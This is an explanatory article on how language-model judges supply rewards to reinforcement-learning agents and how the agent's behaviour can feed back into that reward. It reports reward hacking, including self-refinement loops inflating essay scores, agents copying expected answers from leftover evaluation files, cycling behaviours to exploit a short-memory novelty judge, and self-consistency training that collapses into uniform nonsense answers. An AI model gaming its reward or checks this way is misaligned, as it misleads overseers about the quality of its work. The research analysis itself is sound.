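# Feedback loops between learning agents and the language models that reward them

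## What is the loop between a learning agent and the language model that rewards it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and reward. In each situation, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, the situation is usually a prompt and the action is the whole answer. An agent that browses websites or repairs software takes many actions in one rollout before it receives any reward.

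In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an agent that balances a pole on a cart and earns one point for each time step the pole stays up. Nothing the agent learns can change that rule. Few of the things people want from a language model can be scored by such a rule. A computer can run a program against tests or compare a sum with the known answer, but it has no similar check for sound advice or a fair summary. Developers therefore use a second model, the judge, to supply the reward. The judge is shaped by data and instructions, and in many current designs the agent supplies some of these. The agent's behaviour then changes its own reward, which in turn changes its behaviour.

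### From a judge's score to a change in the agent

Some judges are reward models, which means that developers have trained them to output a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out the standard recipe. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training minimises

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the score of the answer that the raters preferred, r⁻ is the score of the answer that they rejected, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88% that the raters' choice wins. Only the difference enters the formula, so the scores have no absolute meaning. Discriminative reward models output the score alone; generative ones write a critique and derive the score from it. The cheapest judge needs no training at all. A developer prompts an ordinary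 language model with grading instructions, often a list of criteria known as a rubric, and uses the verdict as the reward.

A common way to turn scores into learning is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied at larger scale to DeepSeek-R1. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

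A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Each answer is compared with the others in its group, so the method needs no separate network to predict what reward to expect. The comparison also cancels any error the judge makes equally on every answer, such as scoring them all half a point too high, but it doesn't cancel an error on a single answer. Suppose all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong, and the judge gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. That over-reward (a reward for a wrong answer) produces an advantage of about 2.6, against −0.4 for each of the other seven, and the whole update pushes the agent towards a mistake.

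Let θ stand for the numbers inside the agent that training adjusts, and φ for the corresponding numbers inside the judge. The policy is then π_θ, and r_φ(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the quantity that training maximises as

J(θ, φ) = E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E is an average over prompts and answers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the agent before training. A larger β keeps the agent closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it change more in pursuit of reward. The penalty is common but optional: *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it in its statement of GRPO, and *Implicit Hierarchical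 GRPO* (2026) leaves it out. The penalty also doesn't prevent all drift. In the experiments of *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), the distribution over answers barely moved under a fixed KL budget, but the probabilities the model assigned to the questions kept drifting throughout training.

D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from the policy. It includes the policy's rollouts and, if the design lets the policy influence them, the next tasks and the material the judge receives with an answer.

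### The one-way arrangement and its limits

Developers usually fix the judge at some φ₀, draw prompts from a fixed list and update only θ. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, it trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then optimised the language model against it on 31,000 prompts. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a recent case in which a frozen critic model rated each candidate idea for a machine-learning task as an improvement, a tie or a loss. A majority vote over repeated ratings determined the agent's reward, which was +1 for an improvement and −1 for anything else, and no real experiment checked the verdict during training. In such a run, D(θ) changes because the agent's answers change, but this has no effect on φ.

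A judge that is accurate on the kinds of answers its makers trained or tested it on may be less accurate on others. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models, especially discriminative ones, become less reliable when the questions change in subject or difficulty, or when the reasoning changes in format. Reinforcement learning routinely produces new formats of reasoning. Still, a judge's accuracy does not always decline during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, trained for 100 steps against a judge calibrated beforehand. Over 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers at every stage. This result is encouraging, but 100 steps on questions with an answer key is a fairly mild test.

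The obvious remedy is to retrain the judge on the agent's current answers, which is why developers began repeating the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in rounds. But human labels are expensive, and each round needs new ones because the old comparisons only cover earlier answers. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the cost of annotation as a drawback of conventional reward models and describes a replacement in which the network under training grades its own rollouts against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek claims that the resulting scores are highly robust. Other developers let a model write the practice tasks, for much the same reason. Both methods give the agent some influence over its reward.

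### Four ways in which the agent can act back

The *input loop* is the least conspicuous. In it, φ stays fixed but the agent changes what the judge receives. Judges usually receive more than the answer itself, such as a rubric, rival answers for comparison or a record of earlier behaviour, and each of these can depend on θ. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives a rubric by comparing a student model's current rollouts with those of a stronger teacher. A verifier then checks each answer against the rubric, without access to the teacher's answers, and GRPO updates the student. The student's next rollouts shape the next rubric, so the standard can change while the verifier's weights stay fixed.

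Comparing the agent's answers with one another has a similar effect. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards each rollout by its win rate against the other rollouts for the same prompt. An answer that beats all the others early in training may lose to most of the answers the agent produces later, even with the same judge and criterion. The method also adds new criteria as training proceeds, with half of the total weight on the newest. These additions follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent's behavior, so they change the reward without creating a feedback loop.

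In the *retraining loop* the agent supplies the judge's training data. The judge's parameters become a function of the agent's:

φ*(θ) = the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

where L is the judge's average error on data from D(θ). The dependence on θ enters even if every label is correct, because the policy determines which answers the judge learns from at all. Gauthier and colleagues, who analyse repeated RLHF as a Stackelberg game (one side moves first and the other responds), point out that standard algorithms ignore this dependence. They compute each update of θ as if φ were going to stay where it is.

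A *shared-model loop* arises when the agent and judge share weights. In the extreme case, φ = θ, as in self-rewarding language models and DeepSeek-V4, so every update to the agent also updates the judge. Sharing only some of the weights can also cause trouble. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) examines a model in which one small set of added weights learns both to write programs and to pick the better of two programs with a one-token answer. The concern is that training on such short answers pulls the weights away from ordinary code, so that the training reward rises while results on unseen problems stagnate or fall.

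The connection between agent and judge is weaker when they share only a starting point. The judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* is a frozen copy of the agent's initial weights (φ = θ₀), so later updates to the agent don't change it. But the two begin with the same training and plausibly many of the same blind spots, and the judge is poorly equipped to penalise errors it shares with the agent.

The agent can also change which tasks come next. Through this *task loop*, it influences what it learns even if the judge marks every answer correctly, because the reward covers only the questions asked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes systems such as R-Zero, in which a proposer learns to write problems at the edge of a solver's ability. R-Zero uses no human-written tasks, and x itself comes from D(θ). It also shows that the categories overlap,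 because its proposer and solver share a base model as well as a curriculum.

### Drift, collapse and shared error

*Reward drift* is a change over training in how the reward relates to true quality, where the agent's influence on the judge or its inputs causes the change. Think of a driving examiner who works for ten years in a town where everybody rolls through stop signs. He comes to regard the habit as normal and passes candidates whom he would once have failed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses a close relative, in which a criterion such as "factual accuracy" comes to mean something different once most answers are correct, and offers a simple measure:

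Drift = 1 − corr(s_t, s_0)

Drift is one minus the correlation between the scores under a criterion at step t and the original scores. The measure is useful, but it tracks changes in the scores rather than in their accuracy. It can't distinguish a judge that has improved from one that has got worse, and it misses the change entirely if a judge becomes more lenient to every answer by the same amount.

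*Curriculum collapse* happens when the tasks a system writes for itself narrow to a few kinds or stop teaching it anything. Similarly, a pianist who picks her own practice pieces, and likes to feel she has made progress each day, can find after a year that she has learned forty waltzes in the same key.

The third failure, *mutual reinforcement of errors*, needs two parties. For example, when two colleagues learning Spanish correct each other's sentences, one may get a past tense wrong and the other may pick it up, so that each then confirms the other's mistake. Gauthier and colleagues call a version of this "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model and retraining on the resulting answers strengthens that error.

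The simulation suggests that retraining with correct labels can fail to repair the blind spot partly because the reward model lacks the capacity to learn from them. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from a buffer of 50 recent actions, each labelled with its true value. The policy first moved towards the best action and then drifted away from it. Collapse was particularly likely when the network was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger network could make ordinary retraining work much better.

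### How this differs from hacking a fixed judge

Reward hacking is the familiar case of an agent that earns high scores without doing good work, and it requires no loop. Let q(x, y) be the true quality of an answer. A fixed judge has an error

e(x, y) = r_φ₀(x, y) − q(x, y)

for every possible answer, including answers that nobody has yet written, and all these errors exist before the first step of training. The agent can only find them. Training shifts probability towards answers where e is large, and the average reward pulls away from the average quality, but the error attached to any particular answer stays the same. With a moving reward, e depends on the history of training. An answer that the judge scored correctly at the start may earn an over-reward a thousand steps later, because the agent's own rollouts have changed φ or the material that the judge receives.

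Chen and colleagues treat reward hacking as a special case of the "self-confirming loop". That is reasonable for a catalogue of symptoms, but it obscures when the error arose, and the remedy depends on that. Starting with a more accurate judge reduces the number of errors present when training begins, but it offers less protection against new errors that training creates.

Reward can rise while quality stays flat whether the judge changes with the agent or stays frozen, so these curves alone don't show that the loop caused the failure. *RLVP* (2026) used the agent's own model as a critic that looked for rule violations in the agent's behaviour. The critic's verdicts served as the reward in a setting where every attempt at the task failed. The critic caught every violation that a hard-coded rule caught, but training on the rule succeeded in every run while training on the critic achieved nothing.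 A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the failure did not depend on the critic changing along with the agent. The paper attributes it to the critic's false alarms, which occurred at a rate of about 6%.

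## How can the reward change when the judge's weights do not?

In the input loop, a frozen judge's verdict depends partly on material that the agent has helped to produce. The reward for an answer y at step t is then

r_t(y) = r_φ₀(x, y, h_t)

where h_t is a record of what the agent has done so far, such as a list of the skills it has mastered or the earlier drafts of an essay. In adversarial imitation learning the reward also moves with the agent, but there it moves because training keeps updating the judge.

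### A judge that reads the agent's record

An agent in a large simulated world could practise endless tasks, most of them pointless variations on each other, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to distinguish worthwhile tasks from these variations. The model influences which tasks the agent practises, and therefore which rewards the agent can earn. The simulator rewards the agent for completing a task, so the language model does not score rollouts.

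OMNI first tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and calculates its learning progress:

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

Here p_recent is a running average of the agent's success rate on the task, p_gradual is a slower average of the same rate, and f magnifies differences between low success rates. A rise from 0% to 10% counts for 0.5, while a rise from 90% to 100% counts for about 0.01. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

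The system then labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting and asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do it. It repeats this with the most successful unlabeled task until every task has a label. Boring tasks keep a thousandth of their sampling weight. Once the agent can collect wood, the prompt includes that fact, and the agent almost never practices the numerical variations, practicing something like placing a table instead.

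Zhang and colleagues tried this in three simulated worlds. Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, had 15 useful tasks mixed with 90 numerical variations and 1,023 tasks that the experimenters set to always fail. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 possible tasks. AI2-THOR simulates a kitchen, and GPT-4 also invented the tasks there. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

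| World | Random choice of task | Learning progress only | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, useful tasks and variations | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, useful tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did about as well as a hand-written oracle that knew which tasks were useful. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because its two baselines drew on randomly generated tasks that were often too difficult. Part of the gap therefore reflects GPT-4's ability to propose feasible tasks.

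In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues added tasks with different names and identical goals, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, which would be right for an agent that understood English. This agent did not, and had to learn each name separately. It learned 307 tasks, compared with 389 with the oracle. When they added a note to the prompt that the agent had no prior knowledge of language, it learned 393. A better description of the agent was enough to correct the judge without changing its weights. Presumably a frozen judge can also become less accurate during training, if a description that was accurate at the start goes out of date.

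### What enters the archive

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed list of tasks with an archive that starts with a few seed tasks and grows without limit. The system picks an archived task at random, retrieves the ones most similar to it, and asks a language model to use them to propose a task that is new and learnable. A model then writes the simulated world and the reward function as Python code.

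Before training starts, the system compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive in a second judgement, and discards the proposal if the verdict is "uninteresting". Otherwise an agent trains on the task. If the agent passes a success check, also written by a language model, the task enters the archive as learned. If the agent keeps failing after several modifications, the task enters as failed.

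Removing either the archive or the judgements of interestingness made the generated tasks significantly less diverse and reduced the number of new, interesting tasks that the system created and solved. Both results favour the design, but both have limitations. The diversity runs skipped training and treated every task as solved. A language model decided which solved tasks counted as interesting, so that count depends partly on the kind of judge the experiment was meant to assess.

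Such an archive also preserves the judge's mistakes. Suppose it holds ten tasks, two of which involve kicking a ball into a goal. A random draw picks one of these 20% of the time. If the judge wrongly admits five near-copies of them, the proportion rises to 7 in 15, or about 47%, and more of the next proposals will involve kicking balls. The copies also displace other tasks from the judge's comparisons. If the judge receives only the five tasks nearest to a proposal, and all five are versions of the same task, it cannot detect that the proposal also repeats a sixth.

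When the judge wrongly rejects a novel task, the system discards it, so no later task can build on it and the judge never compares anything with it. This error is easier to undo than accepting a duplicate, because the same idea may come up again and be judged again, while a duplicate stays in the archive permanently.

The labels "learned" and "failed" also affect which tasks the system generates next. In a user study by Faldor and colleagues, 50 participants agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time. In one run, the agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the pushing. That is sensible if the agent really failed, but if the check was faulty, the system abandoned a line of tasks for no good reason.

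### Why novelty scores fall

Judges of novelty can be language models or simple formulas, and the formulas make the effect of a growing archive easier to see. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, include this one among several measures:

novelty_t(v) = 1 − max over j < t of sim(v, v_j)

The vector v represents a solution, v_j represents an earlier solution, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Adding solutions to the archive can raise the maximum similarity or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, so the novelty of any particular behaviour can only fall or stay the same as the archive grows.

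If the system admits only items with a novelty of at least ε, every pair in the archive is at least ε apart. Only finitely many directions can be that far apart in a space of fixed dimension, so admissions must eventually stop. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this limit may be too remote to matter, and the agent is likely to run out of new things it can do long before reaching it. The same reasoning applies to rewards for semantic coverage in self-written problems.

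If the score is instead the average distance from everything in the archive, an exact repetition can get a high novelty score. For example, if the archive holds one copy of A and nine unrelated items (similarity 0), repeating A scores 0.9, whereas the nearest-neighbour formula gives it zero.

Designers usually want the novelty score to fall when an agent repeats itself, because the repeated behaviour is in fact less novel. Reward drift begins when the record no longer matches what the agent has done. The falling score is most useful when the agent still has many worthwhile behaviours within reach, as in Crafter, where numerical variations would otherwise take up much of its practice. It helps less when progress depends on refining something the agent has already found.

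Evidence from machine-learning agents suggests that novelty and progress can be almost unrelated. Bhushan and colleagues ran agents on ten competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. In all the systems, performance improved while novelty relative to the agent's own earlier attempts declined. For the GPT-5 agent, changes in novelty and performance from one attempt to the next had a correlation of −0.021. On three of the tasks, they also compared search methods, including an evolutionary one that develops new programs from earlier ones. Greedy search, which always expands the best solution so far, performed best. The evolutionary method's novelty started lower than greedy search's but stayed steadier. None of these agents were rewarded for novelty, so the decline came from ordinary refinement.

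A GPT-5 run on cassava leaf diseases shows why Bhushan and colleagues propose a novelty bonus. The agent found an unusual approach by its fourth attempt, then refined it for six attempts with no change in accuracy. A bonus might have pushed it to try something else.

Still, another result from the study should make designers cautious about rewarding novelty alone. GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 on a 0–4 scale of novelty relative to human solutions. As a check, the researchers also scored solutions written for a different competition, and these averaged 2.39, so a solution can score higher on novelty by answering the wrong question.

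### What a limited memory rewards

Judges can't always compare a new behaviour with everything that came before. If a judge remembers only the last two behaviours and gives a reward of 1 to anything it doesn't remember, an agent can collect the full reward for ever by cycling through three behaviours.

| Step | Behaviour | Memory before the step | Reward with memory of two | Reward with full archive |
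|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | empty | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C | A, B | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A | B, C | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | B | C, A | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | C | A, B | 1 | 0 |

After 300 steps, the agent has earned 300 points for three behaviours, whereas with a full archive it would have earned three. The judge's verdict on A was correct at step 1 and wrong at step 4, although its weights were the same. Training can also favour the cycle over exploration, because a new behaviour D earns no more than A if it works and may earn nothing if it fails. A longer memory makes the trick harder but doesn't prevent it, since the agent needs only k + 1 behaviours to get around a memory of k items.

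Retrieval by similarity is a better defence than a longer list of recent behaviours. OMNI-EPIC searches the whole archive for the tasks nearest to a proposal, so a repeat of A should retrieve the original A, however long ago it was added. This works only if the search rates the two as similar.

The main judge in Bhushan and colleagues' study falls somewhere between these designs. It is GPT-5 with a scoring guide, and it receives the plan, code and summary of the current attempt and of every earlier one. When the earlier material exceeds 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), the system drops code, starting with the oldest attempts, but keeps the plans and summaries. Once an old attempt's code is gone, the judge has to compare the current code with descriptions, some of which the agent wrote. This makes the judge more likely to get the comparison wrong when two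 approaches differ mainly in their code, or when the agent repeats an approach with a newly worded plan.

This probably had little effect on the study, because its runs had at most ten attempts. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts for novelty, and GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.732 with their ratings. Three other large models reached between 0.685 and 0.703, while the smaller GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.544. The nearest-neighbour formula reached 0.637 and the average-distance formula 0.503. GPT-5's errors also showed no significant trend as the record grew. These are good results for measuring novelty, but they don't establish how reliable the judge would be as a reward, because no agent in the study was learning to raise its scores.

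### When the record is the agent's own drafts

In a refinement loop, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it and comments, and the model revises. Neither model's weights change, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but the score can still diverge from the draft's quality. Pan, He and colleagues tested such a loop on 23 college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). The same model acted as author and judge, GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another, and revised each essay five times. Three people rated each version using the judge's rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

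With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The experimenters also had the same model score the essays without access to the earlier drafts and comments. This "offline" judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. The same weights therefore gave the same essays higher scores when the prompt included the revision history.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but the offline judge was also the same model, so this can't be the whole explanation. Their other experiments suggest that shared history also matters. They gave the author and the judge either one or three previous rounds each. When both received the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed,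 the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one side had more history than in the one-round case. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the gap may still be real.

Grammar was the only criterion on which scores from both GPT-3.5 and the human raters kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after one revision or declined towards the end. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap narrowed as the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

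A second 2024 paper, by a different group whose first author is also named Pan, describes how tweets became more toxic as a model repeatedly rewrote them to increase engagement. The engagement score did not account for toxicity, whereas the essay judge misapplied criteria that were already in its rubric.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that revise their own instructions and skills. An edit with no real content raised the measured score, which the paper compares to the findings of both 2024 papers. This is a later observation rather than a controlled repeat of the essay experiment. The paper also reports that tuning the judge gave a misleading impression of its accuracy. After adjustment on 15 directories, the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. If the 15 were among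 the 54, agreement on the others was about 41%. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that accuracy on standard tests may not predict how well a reward model works in use.

Old evaluation records can also reach the agent directly. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, and some copied the expected answers from them. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tasks. With the files deleted and the tools removed, the score was 32 out of 47 (68.1%).

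## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A model can be rewarded on a maths problem without an answer key if it attempts the problem many times. Correct attempts all end in the same number, while mistakes can end in many different ones, so the most common answer is often right. A self-consistency reward gives each attempt credit for agreeing with the model's other attempts. Unlike the model's inflated scores in the essay experiment, these scores are used for training, so every update changes both the answers and the standard for marking them.

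### Votes, frequencies and confidence

Suppose the policy writes G answers to one question. Let p_j be the share of them that give answer j, and let m be the most common answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, compare two rewards built from these shares:

Majority vote: r_i = 1 if answer i equals m, and 0 otherwise

Frequency: r_i = the share p_j of the answer that attempt i gives

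Both need answers that a program can match, such as a final number. A confidence reward needs only the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. One version is the average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here |y| is the length of the answer and y_t is its t-th token. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several related methods, including rewards for low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token). It also lists systems such as R-Zero that write their own problems and mark the answers by majority vote.

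Now take ten answers to a question. Six share one error, three are correct and one contains a different error.

| Answers | Correct reward | Majority vote | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the shared error | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Three correct | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| One with another error | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean reward error | – | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The vote is wrong about nine answers out of ten. The frequency reward is more accurate, but it also trains the model toward the shared error. In GRPO, each copy of that error has an advantage of about +0.8 under either rule, while each correct answer has an advantage of −1.2 under the vote and −0.9 under the frequency reward.

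### Why the most common answer takes over

The proof is short for a single question with a fixed set of possible answers. The policy gives answer i a number z_i, called a logit, and a probability p_i proportional to e^(z_i). With a large group, the frequency reward for answer i is simply p_i. A standard form of policy gradient then changes each logit at a rate equal to that answer's reward minus the average reward:

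dz_i/dt = p_i − S, where S = Σ_j p_j²

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this equation among others. Let a be the most common answer and b any other. S is the same for both, so it cancels when we compare them:

d/dt ln(p_a / p_b) = p_a − p_b

The right-hand side is positive, so a's lead grows. The reward for a is at least the average, so p_a never falls. The ratio p_b/p_a only shrinks, so the gap p_a − p_b never narrows. The logarithm therefore keeps growing at no less than its initial rate, and p_b goes to zero for every b, whether or not a is correct. With a large group, a majority vote almost always picks a, so the right-hand side is close to 1 and p_b goes to zero faster.

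In the example, the shared error starts at 60%, the correct answer at 30% and the other error at 10%. With the frequency reward and steps of size one, the correct answer falls to 25%, 19%, 12% and 6% over four steps. Real groups are small, so the runner-up sometimes wins the vote by chance, and a run can occasionally converge on an answer that began in second place.

Confidence rewards have the same effect. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer and the KL penalty has weight β, the best new policy is

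π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 60%, 30% and 10% into about 78%, 20% and 2%. He et al. call this sharpening. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that all rewards of this kind, whether they use votes or confidence, sharpen the model's initial distribution.

Sharpening helps on questions where the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose that, on 70 of 100 questions, a model answers correctly 60% of the time. On the other 30, it answers correctly only 30% of the time, because it makes one particular error more often. Its overall accuracy is 51%. Complete sharpening raises this to 70% without an answer key, but the model then never answers the other 30 questions correctly. Before training, at least one of eight attempts was correct on about 98% of the questions. Afterward, that figure is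 also 70%.

### From a ceiling to a collapse

The proof covers one question at a time. On its own, it implies that accuracy will rise to a ceiling, set by the share of questions on which the model's majority answer is correct, and stay there. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that accuracy can end up much lower.

At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and each solution that matched the majority answer earned a reward of 1. The researchers trained the model this way on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With two of the training sets, it roughly matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the answer key. With the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with the key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about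 75% of what training with the key eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH, one of the easier sets, continued for more than two full passes.

The reward jumped as accuracy fell, so the reward curve alone did not reveal the problem. The KL divergence from the original model also jumped. By then the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always agree. Since the same weights handle every question, training can find a single habit that earns the maximum reward on all of them. On hard problems, that habit is presumably easier to learn than the mathematics.

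To test whether updating the labels during training had caused the collapse, the researchers had the original model vote on every problem before training and kept those answers as fixed labels. Many of these labels must have been wrong, but the agent could no longer change them by giving more uniform answers. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, so the feedback loop, rather than errors in the first set of labels, seems to have caused the collapse. The result also weakens the case for the method, since updating the labels risked collapse and brought little benefit.

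Easier problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it completed three passes without collapsing and reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on the whole dataset with the answer key. They could select that third without labels, by measuring how strongly the original model's answers to each problem agreed.

### Noise, coupling and skew

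Yuan and colleagues measure what goes wrong with three quantities. Noise is the mean reward error in the example above. With r_i* for the correct reward,

noise = mean of |r_i − r_i*|

A majority vote gives noise of p_m + p_t when the majority is wrong, where p_t is the share of correct answers, and no noise when the majority is right. The frequency reward does worse when the majority is right. If the six matching answers in the example were correct, its noise would be 0.34.

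Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion:

coupling = 1 − mean of |r_i − r̃_i|

where r̃_i is the reward that the policy's own answers would give under the same rule. For a single model marking itself by majority vote, the two are identical and coupling is 1.

Skew concerns the direction of the errors. FP is the average over-reward and FN the average under-reward:

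skew = FN/FP − p_t/(1 − p_t)

The second term is the ratio to expect if errors fell on right and wrong answers at random. A negative value indicates a drift towards over-reward. The measure is hard to interpret for a single question. In the example, FN is 0.3 and FP is 0.6, so skew is 0.5 − 0.43 = +0.07, which counts as slight under-reward. This is because most of the answers are wrong, so random errors would also fall mostly on wrong answers. If we pool the question with three others on which all ten answers are right, skew becomes 0.5 − 4.7 = −4.2. The over-reward is now clear because most answers are right, yet most errors favour wrong ones.

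To separate the three effects, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, where the correct reward is always available, and deliberately corrupted the rewards. They flipped some at random to set the noise level, then changed which kind of answer the flips affected, then tied the rewards to the model's current predictions.

More reward noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. At a given noise level, accuracy was higher when the errors under-rewarded correct answers than when they over-rewarded wrong ones. Under-rewarding weakens the reinforcement of correct answers, while over-rewarding makes a specific mistake more likely. Coupling reinforced the majority's behavior, so it improved results when the majority was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

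When the researchers ran real self-rewarding methods on the same arithmetic problems, noise built up during training and shifted towards over-reward. A small model doing arithmetic is very different from a frontier system, but this is one of the few settings where anyone has varied these factors separately.

### Getting a second opinion

Several remedies make the reward depend less on the current policy's answers to the exact question in hand. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, propose three versions. The first rewrites each question in different words and lets the two versions mark each other:

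r_i = 1 if answer i to the original question matches the majority answer to the paraphrase

and the same in reverse. An error that depends on the wording of one question will no longer confirm itself.

The second version takes the majority vote from a teacher, a slowly moving average of the model's own past weights:

teacher_k = α_k · teacher_(k−1) + (1 − α_k) · student_k

The weight α_k approaches 1 during training, so the teacher changes less and less, and near the end its labels are nearly fixed. The third version combines the teacher with the paraphrases.

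Co-rewarding trained stably in the experiments and beat other self-rewarding methods by an average of 3.31% on mathematical tests. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on MATH with the first version, scored 93.7% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, compared with 87.3% when trained with the answer key. Before any training, it had scored 27.8% on GSM8K but 72.4% on the harder MATH500, so much of the gain probably came from how it presented its answers. On AIME24, the hardest of the mathematical tests, all three versions scored slightly below a plain majority vote.

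Neither mechanism prevents a model from giving the same answer to every question. A model that replies "0" to everything also replies "0" to paraphrases, and a teacher that follows it for long enough will eventually reply "0" as well. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use the same example to argue for rewarding the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. In their data, the intermediate steps of a correct solution usually pointed to its final answer early on, while those of an incorrect one shifted between answers for longer. They reward solutions whose steps point to the final answer early, and report results close to those from training with an answer key.

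Yuan and colleagues' own remedy uses an ensemble. Two policies each write eight answers to a question, and the method averages the two sets of shares before finding the majority. The reward is

r_i = (1 − α) · (average share of answer i) + α · (1 if answer i is the majority, 0 otherwise)

where α is the ensemble's confidence in the majority answer. A strong consensus therefore makes the reward behave like a vote, and a weak one leaves some credit for minority answers. The method also limits how many copies of each answer enter the update, and uses fewer copies of the majority answer when the policies disagree. Each policy trains on different questions, which helps to keep them different. At the end, the researchers merge the two into one model.

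They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and tested it on six sets of competition problems. Average accuracy comes from eight attempts at each problem.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's explicit verdicts on its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
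| Confidence | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The ensemble's accuracy is 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) above that of the best other self-rewarding method and 1.4 points (3.6%) below that of training with the answer key. The ensemble kept improving as the unlabelled training data grew from about 8,000 to about a million samples, while the other self-rewarding methods were less steady.

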